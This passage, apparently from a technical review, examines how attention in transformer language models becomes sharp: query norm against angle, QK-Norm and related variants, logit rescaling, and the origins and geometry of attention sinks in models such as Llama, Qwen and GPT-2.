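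A layer adds up the outputs of many heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 heads with 128 dimensions each could together fill all 4,096 dimensions if their outputs didn't overlap. The layer's output occupies fewer dimensions than that, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the output matrix, which compresses the combined outputs. The dimension of a layer's output therefore doesn't show whether a few directions make its heads sharp.

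### From a direction to its history

The edits to trained models are good evidence that particular directions help determine where a head attends, but they can't show that the head became sharp by moving along those directions. In the four-term example, term 3 adds 4 to the gap because σ = 4, x·u = 2 and v·(y_A − y_B) = 1. Training might have reached this by raising σ from 1 to 4 with u and v fixed, as in the growth reading. It might equally have turned v until it separated the two tokens, or changed the token vectors in earlier layers. Deleting the term from the finished model has the same effect in every case.

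In the small model that Franco and colleagues trained, the leading query-side singular vector reached its final direction only around step 1,500. The next one kept shifting until about step 4,000, when one of the features it had to match also moved abruptly. This differs from what we would expect if attention sharpened along directions that had already settled.

Pythia's public checkpoints would allow a direct test in a real language model. One could take the few singular directions that account for most of a trained head's logit gap and measure how much of the gap those same directions account for at each earlier checkpoint. If attention sharpens through growth along fixed directions, their share should be high early on, while the gap is still small, and stay high as the gap widens. If their share instead rises with the gap, the head's directions were still changing as its attention sharpened.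 Computing new singular vectors at each checkpoint can't distinguish these cases, because the vectors may rotate between checkpoints.

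## Vector length against angle as the source of sharpness

Training can widen the gap between two tokens' logits by making the query and key vectors longer, or by turning them. The dot product separates the two:

s = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d,

where ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the lengths (norms) of the query and key, and θ is the angle between them. Every logit in a row has the same ‖q‖. Doubling it doubles every gap and leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, just as halving the softmax temperature would. The query norm therefore acts as an inverse temperature for its row. Key norms and cosines differ from token to token, so they can change which token wins.

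Take a head with d = 64 and two keys, A and B, 60 degrees apart. The query and both keys have length 8, so each logit is 8 cos θ. The query starts between the keys, 20 degrees from A and 40 degrees from B.

| Change | A's logit | B's logit | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.1 | 0.80 |
| Query twice as long | 15.0 | 12.3 | 0.94 |
| Query turned 20 degrees towards B | 6.1 | 7.5 | 0.20 |
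| Key B 25% longer | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.46 |
| Query turned 80 degrees away from B | 4.0 | −4.0 | 0.9997 |

Doubling the query's length sharpens attention on A. Turning the query by 20 degrees gives B the larger weight, with the same sharpness as before. In the last row, attention is sharpest although the query is 60 degrees from A. Pointing the query straight at A would give A a weight of only 0.98, because the query would still have a cosine of 0.5 with B. Attention is sharpest when the query points along the difference between the keys, so very sharp attention doesn't require a high cosine between the query and the chosen key.

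### Growth and turning during training

If attention sharpens because the vectors grow along a fixed direction, their lengths should increase while their angles stay steady, whereas sharpening through a change in alignment should change the angles and leave the lengths steady.

The first prediction holds only after growth has gone on for some time. Suppose a query starts with length 8 and training adds a component in a fixed perpendicular direction. When this component reaches 24, the query has turned by 72 degrees and is 25 long. When the component doubles to 48, the query nearly doubles in length but turns by only 9 more degrees. A fixed routing direction in weight space can therefore turn the query a lot in activation space early on.

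Lengths and angles can also change without affecting attention, for example when every key shifts by the same vector, so comparisons across checkpoints need to track the logit gaps too.

Evidence on length alone is easier to find. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, attention sharpened as the query-key scale grew. In trained softmax attention, *Norm×Direction* (2025) found a strong negative correlation between a query's norm and its attention entropy, and no consistent effect of key norms. We would expect this from the formula, but longer queries may also point in different directions from shorter ones, so the correlation doesn't show that length accounts for all the sharpness.

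### A head in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (*Retrieval and competition*, 2026) measured length and angle together in one head of ESM2-8M, a small language model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids. Proteins usually begin with the amino acid methionine. When they masked the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine for 57 of 63 test sequences. It relied mainly on a last-layer head that attends almost exclusively to a start-of-sequence token. When the mask is at an internal position, the same head gives that token a much lower score.

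The start token's key is nearly the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the query. Rotary position encoding splits this head's 16 numbers into eight pairs and rotates each pair at its own frequency. The score is the sum of the eight pairs' contributions, each of which is the product of a query length, a key length and the cosine of the angle between them. Rotation doesn't change length, so any difference in query length must come from the output of earlier layers.

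Jedryszek and Crook split the drop in score from the first position to position 10 into a part due to length and a part due to direction. The table leaves out three frequency bands whose changes were too small or inconsistent to split reliably.

| Rotation period (tokens) | Drop in raw score | Due to length | Due to direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 20% | 80% |
| 63 | 1.4 | 2% | 98% |
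| About 6,300 | 1.7 | 16% | 84% |
| About 20,000 | 2.1 | 41% | 59% |

Across all eight bands, length accounted for 39% and direction for 61%, but length's share ranged from 15% to 62% depending on the reference point. For example, in the fastest band, the query length fell from 1.14 to 0.15 between the two positions, and the cosine fell from about 0.8 to near zero. With position 10 as the reference, length accounts for almost none of the drop, because restoring it would barely change the score when the cosine is near zero. With the first position as the reference, the loss of length alone removes 87% of the score. The reported 50% is an average of these two results.

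Jedryszek and Crook conclude that cosine selects the token and norm sets the contrast. For the query as a whole, this follows from the formula. It fails for a single band, because changing the length of one part of a vector also changes the direction of the whole vector. Suppose token A scores 3 from the fast band and 0 from the others, while token B scores 1 from the fast band and 1.5 from the others. A leads by 3 to 2.5, but if the fast band's query length shrinks seven-fold, B leads by 1.6 to 0.4. The collapse of the fast band may therefore have helped to change which token scored highest, as well as the contrast.

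Swapping parts of the query gave causal evidence that the head needs both the right content and the right rotation. With the mask at an internal position, using the first position's query content brought back methionine in 34% of cases, using its rotation in 1%, and using both in 93%. But the content determines both the query's length and its direction, so these swaps can't separate the effects of length and direction. The study also compares positions in a finished model, so it doesn't show whether the head became sharp during training by lengthening its queries or by turning them.

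### Small cosines in large models

In *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosines between queries and keys in three larger language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. They left out the first token, the usual attention sink, and found that the remaining cosines were small and even the best-matched pairs were far from parallel.

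Small cosines can produce large gaps between attention scores because the query and key vectors are long. Chen and colleagues give typical norms of 15 to 20 for heads with 128 dimensions, so each score, after division by √128, is 20 to 35 times the cosine. Among 8,192 tokens, if all the others have equal scores, a token needs a score 11.2 higher than theirs to get 90% of the weight. With these norms, that requires a cosine 0.32 to 0.56 higher.

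The measured range leaves room for that. If all of a query's cosines lie between a and b, the upper bound of Mudarisov and colleagues on any token's weight tightens to

exp((b − a) ‖q‖ ‖k‖ / √d) / n,

where n is the number of tokens and ‖k‖ is the largest key norm. From the measurements, Chen and colleagues estimate an exponent that implies a cosine range of at least about 0.6 in most cases. At 8,192 tokens, even the lower multiplier of 20 then gives a bound far above 1, which rules out nothing. Their range also excludes the highest and lowest 0.1% of cosines. In a text of 8,000 tokens, that is about eight keys per query at each end, and a sharp head's chosen token could well be among them.

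The average cosine is a poor measure of sharpness. *KeyDiff* (2025) reports that the mean query and mean key had a negative cosine in every head it examined. Chen and colleagues found averages of roughly −0.6 to −0.7 in Llama and Ministral, but between −0.15 and 0.07 in Qwen3. The softmax cancels the mean key's contribution, so this difference between the models doesn't necessarily make their attention sharper or softer. Sharpness depends only on the differences among the cosines, multiplied by the norms.

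### Fixing the lengths

Some architectures remove or restrict vector lengths, so they test whether sharp attention depends on norm growth. The best-known method is QK-Norm, which normalises both queries and keys. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) introduced it to stop large dot products from saturating the softmax. In its example, the logits in a row are 760, 752 and 750, and the first token gets 99.96% of the weight although the scores differ by only about 1%.

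Pure cosines, by contrast, make attention too flat. They lie between −1 and 1, so no two scores can differ by more than 2, and the highest-scoring token in a 32-token row can get at most 19% of the weight. Normalised attention therefore needs a multiplier to become sharp. In a small German-to-English translation model, QK-Norm visibly spread attention over more words and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 19.4 to 24.3.

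Later evidence shows that QK-Norm doesn't reliably soften attention. In *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), language models with QK-Norm had lower attention entropy than those without it, though an earlier study cited there had found the opposite. The models with QK-Norm also had weaker attention sinks and put less attention on the planted facts they had to retrieve, so their sharper attention was not concentrated on the relevant tokens.

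In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) normalise only the keys. The length of a token's query still controls how sharp its attention is, but a key can't attract attention merely by being long. They compared this method with the alternatives in a small image classifier and a 90-million-parameter language model.

| Attention | Query lengths | Key lengths | Image accuracy | Text perplexity |
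|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Free | Free | 72.6% | 28.9 |
| Queries normalised | Fixed | Free | 72.7% | 28.7 |
| QUEST | Free | Fixed | 73.4% | 28.5 |
| QK-Norm with learned multipliers | Restricted | Restricted | 71.6% | 28.6 |

The differences are small and don't suggest that a model needs keys that can grow freely in length. QK-Norm lowered the image classifier's accuracy by one percentage point. It was still worth using in larger image classifiers, because training with ordinary attention crashed under the same recipe. QUEST also trained stably in those larger classifiers and was more accurate than QK-Norm.

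QUEST's attention also seems more even. Govindarajan and colleagues mapped which parts of an image drove the classification, and the overlap with the labelled object was 54% with QUEST, compared with 36% with ordinary attention. These maps combine attention with gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about attention entropy.

A toy task from the same paper gives the growth reading some direct support. A one-layer transformer had to find the one unusual vector in a sequence and read the answer attached to it. In about half the training examples, that vector lay close to a fixed vector b, which offered a shortcut. In failed runs with ordinary attention, the keys of these shortcut tokens kept getting longer. Govindarajan and colleagues explain that the key matrix learns to stretch its input along b, which concentrates attention on the answer whenever b is present. In this report's terms,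 b is a routing direction in activation space, and attention sharpens through growth along it. The same thing happened when they normalised only the queries.

QUEST found the correct solution in 58% of runs across many training settings, the best overall rate, while the QK-Norm variants succeeded in almost none. The task puts QK-Norm at a particular disadvantage, though, because the unusual vector's length was a clue to the answer, and normalising both queries and keys discards it.

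Normalisation can also leave a route for growth. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, applied QK-Norm to latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed version of the keys. After normalising each query and key, the model multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain. The logit becomes

s = Σⱼ uⱼ vⱼ γⱼ δⱼ / √d,

where u and v are the normalised query and key, and γ and δ are the gains, which all tokens share. With 128 coordinates and every gain equal to 1, the logit can't exceed about 11.3. Doubling all the gains raises this ceiling to 45.

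In a 400-million-parameter model, the maximum logit still grew during training, then levelled off. Han and colleagues attribute the growth to the gains, so the model did use some of the scale that normalisation had left available. The plateau isn't necessarily saturation, because the maximum can be high while the gap is small, and a falling learning rate could also have stopped the growth. If the gains grow unequally, they change angles as well as lengths, because they favour some coordinates over others.

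Restricting the scale in this way didn't hurt performance. Han and colleagues compared normalisation with QK-Clip, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever the largest logit passes a threshold, here 100. Normalisation kept the logits lower and raised average accuracy on standard tests from 44.8% to 46.3%. It slowed text generation by less than 2%. The researchers didn't test a model with unrestricted logits.

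### What the lengths were doing

*Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* compares attention with and without QK-Norm at five model sizes. In the smallest models (190 million parameters), QK-Norm reduced validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10. The advantage disappeared in larger models, and at 7 billion parameters the losses were 2.89 without QK-Norm and 2.90 with it. The 7-billion-parameter models differed more in where they attended. When they were given one relevant passage among distracting text, the ratio of attention on the passage to attention on the distractors was 0.27 without QK-Norm and 0.24 with it. An alternative that keeps information about length by encoding it in the vectors' coordinates reached 0.34 and had the lowest loss at every size.

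A more direct experiment in the same paper shuffled the norms among tokens at the same position in different texts and left every direction unchanged. Because norms stayed within each position, the special status of the first token can't explain the results. The table gives the increase in loss for the smallest models.

| Norms shuffled | Ordinary attention | QK-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, all heads together | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
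| Keys, all heads together | 0.188 | 0.0001 |
| Queries, each head separately | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Keys, each head separately | 0.769 | 0.628 |

Shuffling key norms did much more damage than shuffling query norms, which makes sense because key norms can change which token gets the most attention. Shuffling query norms changes which tokens attend sharply but keeps overall sharpness about the same, so its small effect shows that these models depend only modestly on which tokens those are. They may still depend on how sharp attention is overall.

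The last two rows also show that vector length could still vary within these heads under QK-Norm. This version normalises one long vector that joins all 12 heads, so a token can still have a long key in one head and short keys in the others. Normalising each head separately would prevent this. Studies of "QK-Norm" can therefore disagree simply because some fix the length of the joined vector and others fix the length in each head.

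### Multiplying the logits after training

A trained model's sensitivity to the size of its logits gives a rough idea of how far it is from saturation. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, multiplied all the attention logits of small language models by up to 16 without retraining. Within each head this is equivalent to lengthening every query by the same factor, so for given token vectors it can't change which token leads. (Merrill and colleagues' rescaling test multiplied all the parameters, which also affects the rest of the network.)

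If a head splits its attention 60/40 between two tokens, multiplying its logits by 2, 4, 8 or 16 raises the larger weight to 69%, 84%, 96% or 99.8%. The same scaling barely changes the weights of a head that already gives one token 99.97% of its attention.

| Model | Loss at ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Limited mixing between heads | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
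| Independent heads | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 |

Even doubling the logits raised the loss, so these models weren't saturated as a whole. Kerce and Fox report that attention typically covered two or three tokens with the original logits and came close to selecting one when the logits were multiplied by 16. The loss kept rising between factors of 8 and 16, so some heads probably still had small gaps between the logits of their leading tokens.

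Kerce and Fox emphasise that the dense model's loss was only 20% higher at a factor of 16, and they take this as evidence that the models had learned discrete algorithms that don't depend on soft mixing. But if the loss is in nats, as is usual, the rise from 1.80 to 2.16 increases perplexity by 43%, from 6.0 to 8.7. The experiment also lacks a run with uniform attention, or with attention to the second-ranked token. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the models kept most of their performance because they attended to the right token or because poor attention does them little harm in general.

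The models had about 29 million parameters, were trained on grade-school teaching material, and kept the token embeddings in a separate, frozen stream, even in the dense version. They may therefore be closer to or further from saturation than an ordinary language model. Testing each head separately would also be more informative, since a few unsaturated heads could account for most of the rise in loss.

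Amplification can improve performance on texts longer than those the model trained on. In Hu and colleagues' full-attention model, attention spread out in longer texts, and lengthening the query vectors at inference recovered much of the lost retrieval ability. Since lengthening a query can't change how it ranks the tokens, the relevant token must often have still ranked highly, but its lead in score had become too small for the number of competing tokens.

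## Attention sinks: where their keys lie and what ablations change

Attention sinks are a very common form of sharp attention in language models. They are also the form that a single direction is most likely to explain, because a sink draws attention whatever the text is about. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) measured the share of heads in which the first token gets more than 0.3 of the weight, using texts of 2,048 tokens. The share was 80% in Llama 3.1-8B and 55% in Qwen3-4B, but only 1–2% in two Qwen3.5 models and 3% in GPT-OSS-20B. The last three models use modified forms of attention.

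Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how sinks arise in existing models, then trained about forty variants of a 7-billion-parameter model to see which ones still had them. Their *sink ratio* is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of the text receives, on average, more than 30% of the attention. They measured it on texts of 64 tokens, where this threshold is fairly lenient, so a head can count as a sink head without being very sharp. If all the other tokens have equal logits, a token needs a logit 3.3 higher than theirs to get 30% of the attention among 64 tokens, and 6.8 higher among 2,048.

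### From one input direction to a constant vector

The process starts in an early feed-forward block. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the process to a single layer. The block multiplies two projections of the token's normalised vector h together and passes the result through a third matrix. This makes the output in channel k (one of the 4,096 numbers in a token's vector) approximately quadratic in h for the tokens that become sinks. In a few channels, a single eigenvalue dominates the quadratic form, so

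output in channel k ≈ λₖ(s·h)².

Sun and colleagues found that these channels share nearly the same direction s. A token whose vector points along s therefore gets very large values in all of them, in fixed proportions, and doubling its component along s quadruples these values. The values, called *massive activations*, can be thousands of times larger than those in other channels. Later blocks add little to these channels, so the massive activations persist until one of the last blocks cancels them.

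The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore a fixed linear function of its own vector, whereas later tokens also mix in information from earlier ones. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, more than 98% developed massive activations in every model they tested.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, created a new sink in Llama-2-7B by stopping the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens. Amplifying the difference between a token's attention output and the average value vector also created a sink, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. Multiplying the whole output changes its length but not its direction, so this control suggests that direction matters more than length.

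Not every model relies on position in this way. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the start-of-text marker that Llama and Mistral models normally receive. In Llama 3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 94% to 89%, and hardly changed from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 87% to 2%, so that model's sink depends on the marker itself.

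Normalisation then rescales each token's vector before it enters an attention layer. With 4,096 channels, the rescaled vector has length √4096 = 64 (leaving out learned multipliers). Suppose a token has values of 2,000 and 1,000 in two channels and about 1 in all the others. Normalisation turns these into 57.2, 28.6 and about 0.03. If the two massive activations double, they still become 57.2 and 28.6, while the other channels shrink to about 0.014. The result is a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every sink token.

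Normalisation can therefore saturate too. Peng and colleagues show that a small change δ perpendicular to a token's vector changes the normalised vector by δ/r, where r is the root-mean-square size of the vector's entries. In this example r is about 35, so the change has about 1/35 of its effect on an ordinary token with r = 1. Further growth in the massive activations makes the direction more stable but barely changes the key. This fits one training run by Sun and colleagues in which turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

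### Where the sink key lies

The key of a sink token is W_K times this nearly constant vector, so the key is a weighted sum of only a few columns of W_K. Sun and colleagues report that a head's sink keys usually occupy only one or two of its 128 dimensions. The keys of other tokens spread over more dimensions.

In sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink key than to the other keys. The evidence for this is a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. But closeness is a poor guide to logits, because

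‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² − 2 q·k.

A short key can be close to a query even if their dot product is small. For a query of length 10, a key of length 15 with a dot product of 60 has a higher logit than a perpendicular key of length 2, even though it is farther from the query (a distance of 14.3 versus 10.2).

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) plots queries and keys along their first two principal components in models with and without sinks. In models with ordinary attention, the queries cluster near the first token's key, and the other keys lie on the opposite side. In models with gated attention or a learned sink logit (an extra term in the softmax that has no token behind it), the first token's key has no special position, and the queries and keys are both more spread out. Fu and colleagues argue that the two-sided arrangement limits how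 precisely a head can tell content tokens apart.

Part of that arrangement has no effect on attention, because a shift shared by all the keys cancels in the softmax. The sink depends on the separation between the first key and the other keys along directions in which the queries have a consistent component. The plots also compare different models trained on different data, so the absence of a sink may not be the only reason for the wider spread.

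The angle between the sink key and the average key has the same weakness. Park and colleagues' measurements show that it also varies a lot between models.

| Model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Cosine of first key with the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80% | −0.60 |
| Gemma2-9B | 54% | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.5% | 0.12 |
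| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 0.66 |

Park and colleagues treat a negative cosine as the sign of a sink. However, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B have similar cosines, even though sinks are common in one and almost absent in the other. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) notes that studies disagree on this point, since another study places the start token's key near the average key.

Experiments that edit the keys give better evidence. Models that process both images and text often have sinks among the image tokens besides the usual one in the text. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, subtracted the average image key and found that the keys of these image sinks point in almost the same direction as the text sink's key. They then edited the keys in one layer of four models, using 20 images. Removing the component along the text sink's key (or, in Pixtral, moving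 it to its median) cut the image sinks' share of attention within the image to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91–97% of the attention within the image, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length.

This is good causal evidence that the direction of the sink key attracts the attention. The key's length is an unlikely explanation, because the image sinks had unusually short keys in most of the models. Gemma-4 is a partial exception. The keys of its image sinks point the same way, but these sinks appear mostly in layers where the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Editing the keys in those layers left the sinks largely in place.

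Measurements by Li and colleagues also hint at why so many different queries score this key highly. In the third layer of Llama-2-7B, they compared each head's sink key with the strongest singular direction of its query matrix. When the two were closely aligned, almost every query had a positive dot product with the sink key. We would expect this pattern if training had strengthened a single direction for the sink, although a sink's score must also be well above those of the other tokens.

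### Sinks without massive activations

Attention sinks commonly form through massive activations, but they can form without them. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation or the feed-forward blocks of their baseline model and retrained it from scratch. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, although the settings they list (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion.

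| Model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Extra normalisation, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| GeLU feed-forward blocks | 69.3% | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
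| Attention blocks only | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |

Extra normalisation cut the largest activation by 86% but left the sink ratio almost unchanged. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others and produce a sparse vector. Even so, the model with DynamicTanh had more sinks than the baseline. The model made only of attention blocks had the most sinks, although it has no feed-forward block to amplify activations.

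Conversely, in a run described below, the largest activation rose to 38,470 while the sink ratio dropped to 13.0%. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that sink tokens and massive activations coincide less reliably in models that replace some attention layers with linear attention, which needs less compute.

These results separate sinks from massive activations, but they don't establish the geometry of the sink key. Sun and colleagues say that the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token but reaches it by other strategies, which they don't identify. They also don't report how many dimensions the sink keys occupy in the retrained models. Sink keys may be low-dimensional whichever strategy a model uses, or this may be a by-product of normalising massive activations. Measuring the keys in the DynamicTanh model would help distinguish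 these possibilities.

### Room in the head

If sharp attention came from a head having few dimensions, narrow heads should have more sinks. Sun and colleagues found the opposite.

| Head dimension | Sink ratio with 32 heads | Sink ratio with 4,096 dimensions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 16 | 9.8% | 30.8% |
| 32 | 27.9% | 41.1% |
| 64 | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| 128 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 256 | not tested | 52.1% |

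The last column is the fairer comparison because it uses more heads when each head is narrower, which keeps the layer's total size fixed. Most of the effect in that column occurs below 32 dimensions per head, and going from 32 to 128 adds only 5 percentage points.

The sink itself needs hardly any room. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) gives the exact condition under which some query-key matrix can make a set of tokens all score the sink above every other token. The vectors of the querying tokens must lie on one side of a plane through the origin, and so must the differences between the sink's vector and those of the other tokens. One can then choose a vector a with a·x > 0 for every querying token x, and a vector b with b·(y₀ − y) > 0, where y₀ is the sink's vector and y is any other token's. The matrix abᵀ gives the sink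 a lead of

(a·x)(b·(y₀ − y)) / √d > 0.

This matrix has rank one, so even a head of dimension 1 could have a sink.

Sun and colleagues attribute the effect of head dimension to the need to separate the sink key from the other keys. This makes sense if the head also has to select content. A one-dimensional head can select only two keys, one of which would be the sink. A wider head can reserve a direction for the sink and use the rest to distinguish content tokens. So although the sink key is low-dimensional, the head as a whole must not be, which is evidence against the narrowing-spectrum reading as an explanation of sinks.

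Head dimension also affects the size of the logits. If the components of queries and keys have a typical size of 1, the largest possible logit is √d, which is 2.8 for 8 dimensions and 11.3 for 128. A narrow head therefore needs larger components to reach the gap of about 3.3 that the sink ratio requires. It can learn them, but this may take longer. Repeating the experiment with the narrow heads' logits scaled up from the start would separate the effect of having fewer dimensions from the effect of having smaller logits.

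The models with narrow heads were also worse at predicting text, and sinks tend to be rarer in badly tuned models. For example, training at a quarter of the usual learning rate reduced the sink ratio to 18.6%. But prediction quality can't be the whole explanation, because four models with the same perplexity of 10.7 had sink ratios ranging from 11.0% to 56.8%. The one at 11.0% had 8-dimensional heads, while the other three had the standard 128 dimensions and a changed optimiser setting.

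### Gates and context length

A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. It nearly eliminated sinks in the 7-billion-parameter models, but only when these numbers depended on the current token's vector in that layer.

| Gate | Depends on the current vector | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 4.5% | 42.2% |
| One per head | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| One for the whole layer | 31.2% | 44.3% |

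Perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 in all six models. Gates that depended only on a token's position left the sink ratio at 41.1%, and gates that depended only on its original embedding left it at 31.1%.

The gate acts after the softmax, so it can't directly change the attention weights of its own layer. Sinks must therefore disappear because training with a gate leads to different queries and keys. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) partly explains this. When many queries attend to the same token, their outputs share a rank-one pattern, which the gate weakens. The gate also reduces the gradient that flows back to the sink token's value vector.

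In their trained model, directions aligned with the sink kept 74% of their variance after gating, compared with 95% for other directions. But this difference appears only after rescaling every output feature to the same variance. Before rescaling, the gate left 4.7% of the energy in the sink-aligned directions and 4.4% in the others. These measurements come from a finished model, so they don't show why training produced fewer sinks, but they are another case in which low dimension results from sharp attention.

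Gating doesn't always remove sinks. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters, and both versions that had only a gate kept a sink on the first token. A learned sink logit reduced that token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%.

Sun and colleagues also varied which positions counted towards the training loss. The sink ratio stayed between 42% and 46% when the loss covered positions 1 to 256, 1 to 1,024 or 1 to 4,096. It fell to 13.0% when the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, and to 1.2% with only positions 2,048 to 4,096. They conclude that training on short contexts induces most sinks.

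The way they measured the ratio weakens this conclusion. They report using texts of 64 tokens throughout, but these models were never directly trained on predictions that early in a text. The low ratios may therefore be weak evidence about attention at position 3,000, where such a model is meant to work. Its massive activations, up to 38,470, suggest that it still processes some tokens very differently from the rest. A fairer test would measure the sink ratio at the positions that the loss covered.

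### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2's attention sink arises differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the 124-million-parameter version in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. The model's queries include a learned bias b, so q = W_Q x + b, and every logit contains the term b·kⱼ/√d. This term doesn't depend on the querying token, so a key for which it is unusually large draws attention from every query.

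The first token has such a key because of its position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations in three coordinates. In most heads, the key matrix then maps the resulting vector to a key that aligns with b. For other positions, the alignment is mostly negative.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it in the trained model. The table gives the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text to the first token. Uniform attention would give 0.034.

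| Change | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| Position 1's vector replaced by position 2's | 0.017 |
| Processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three massive coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
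| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

Swapping the processed position signals reduced the first token's weight to about the level of uniform attention, while erasing the token's identity made no difference. The query bias and the three coordinates both contribute to the sink, but neither accounts for all of it. Without the bias, the first token still received seven times its uniform share.

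Other architectures do without each of these parts. Many models have no query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues cite work showing sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks and in transformers without position encoding. The attention-only model of Sun and colleagues, with its sink ratio of 73.9%, agrees with this. So the circuit explains GPT-2's sink, but it can't explain sinks in general, and a model trained without one of its parts will probably build a sink from the others. (Why training should favour a sink at all is a separate question.)

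The constant part of the query may carry over. A model without a query bias can produce this constant part through W_Q if its token vectors share a common component. The sink key can then score high for almost every query, as in the aligned heads of Llama-2-7B.

### The fit with saturation along a direction

A single direction explains the sink key well. The key is nearly the same in every text, and editing that direction creates or removes sinks. If training lengthens the queries' component along it, the sink's logit rises for all queries at once. This is a routing direction in activation space, and in GPT-2 one can compute it from the weights as W_Kᵀb. Moving a token's vector in this direction raises the token's logit for every query.

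It is less clear whether attention to sinks is saturated. Park and colleagues found that the first token receives 0.59 of the attention on average in Llama 3.1-8B, and the figure for GPT-2 is 0.56. At a weight of 0.59, the slope of the softmax is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. But an average can combine saturated heads with heads that have no sink, so particular heads may still be saturated. Testing this would require the distribution of weights or logit gaps in each head.

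The evidence on growth during training is also indirect. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training budget, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% while the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Growth in the massive activations can't explain that increase, but growth in the queries or the query-key matrix might. Sun and colleagues didn't track either along the sink direction, and Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed only a finished model. These studies find a routing direction in activation space, but they don't show that the weights moved steadily along a fixed direction to create it, which Xu's account requires.

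The explanation works poorly for heads that select content. In a head where the sink's logit is 8 and the other 63 tokens have logits of 0, the sink gets 98% of the weight. If one content token matches the query and its logit rises to 11, that token gets 95% and the sink 5%. Attention is sharp in both cases, and the sink's logit is the same. The sink direction sets the score that a content token has to beat, but the match that raises one token's logit to 11 has to come from other directions, which vary with the content the head selects.

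## Attention sinks: explanations by function

Sinks can form from different parts in different models, which suggests that they serve some common purpose. Researchers have proposed several purposes. A sink may give idle heads a default output, anchor a coordinate system, or limit how much tokens mix. Another explanation is that sinks are a side effect of how attention measures similarity. The default-output explanation has the best evidence, including a proof, although some sinks do more than provide a default output.

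### A default for idle heads

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight. It can still write almost nothing to the residual stream by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that does this. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the start-of-text token. In the paper's example, the start-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

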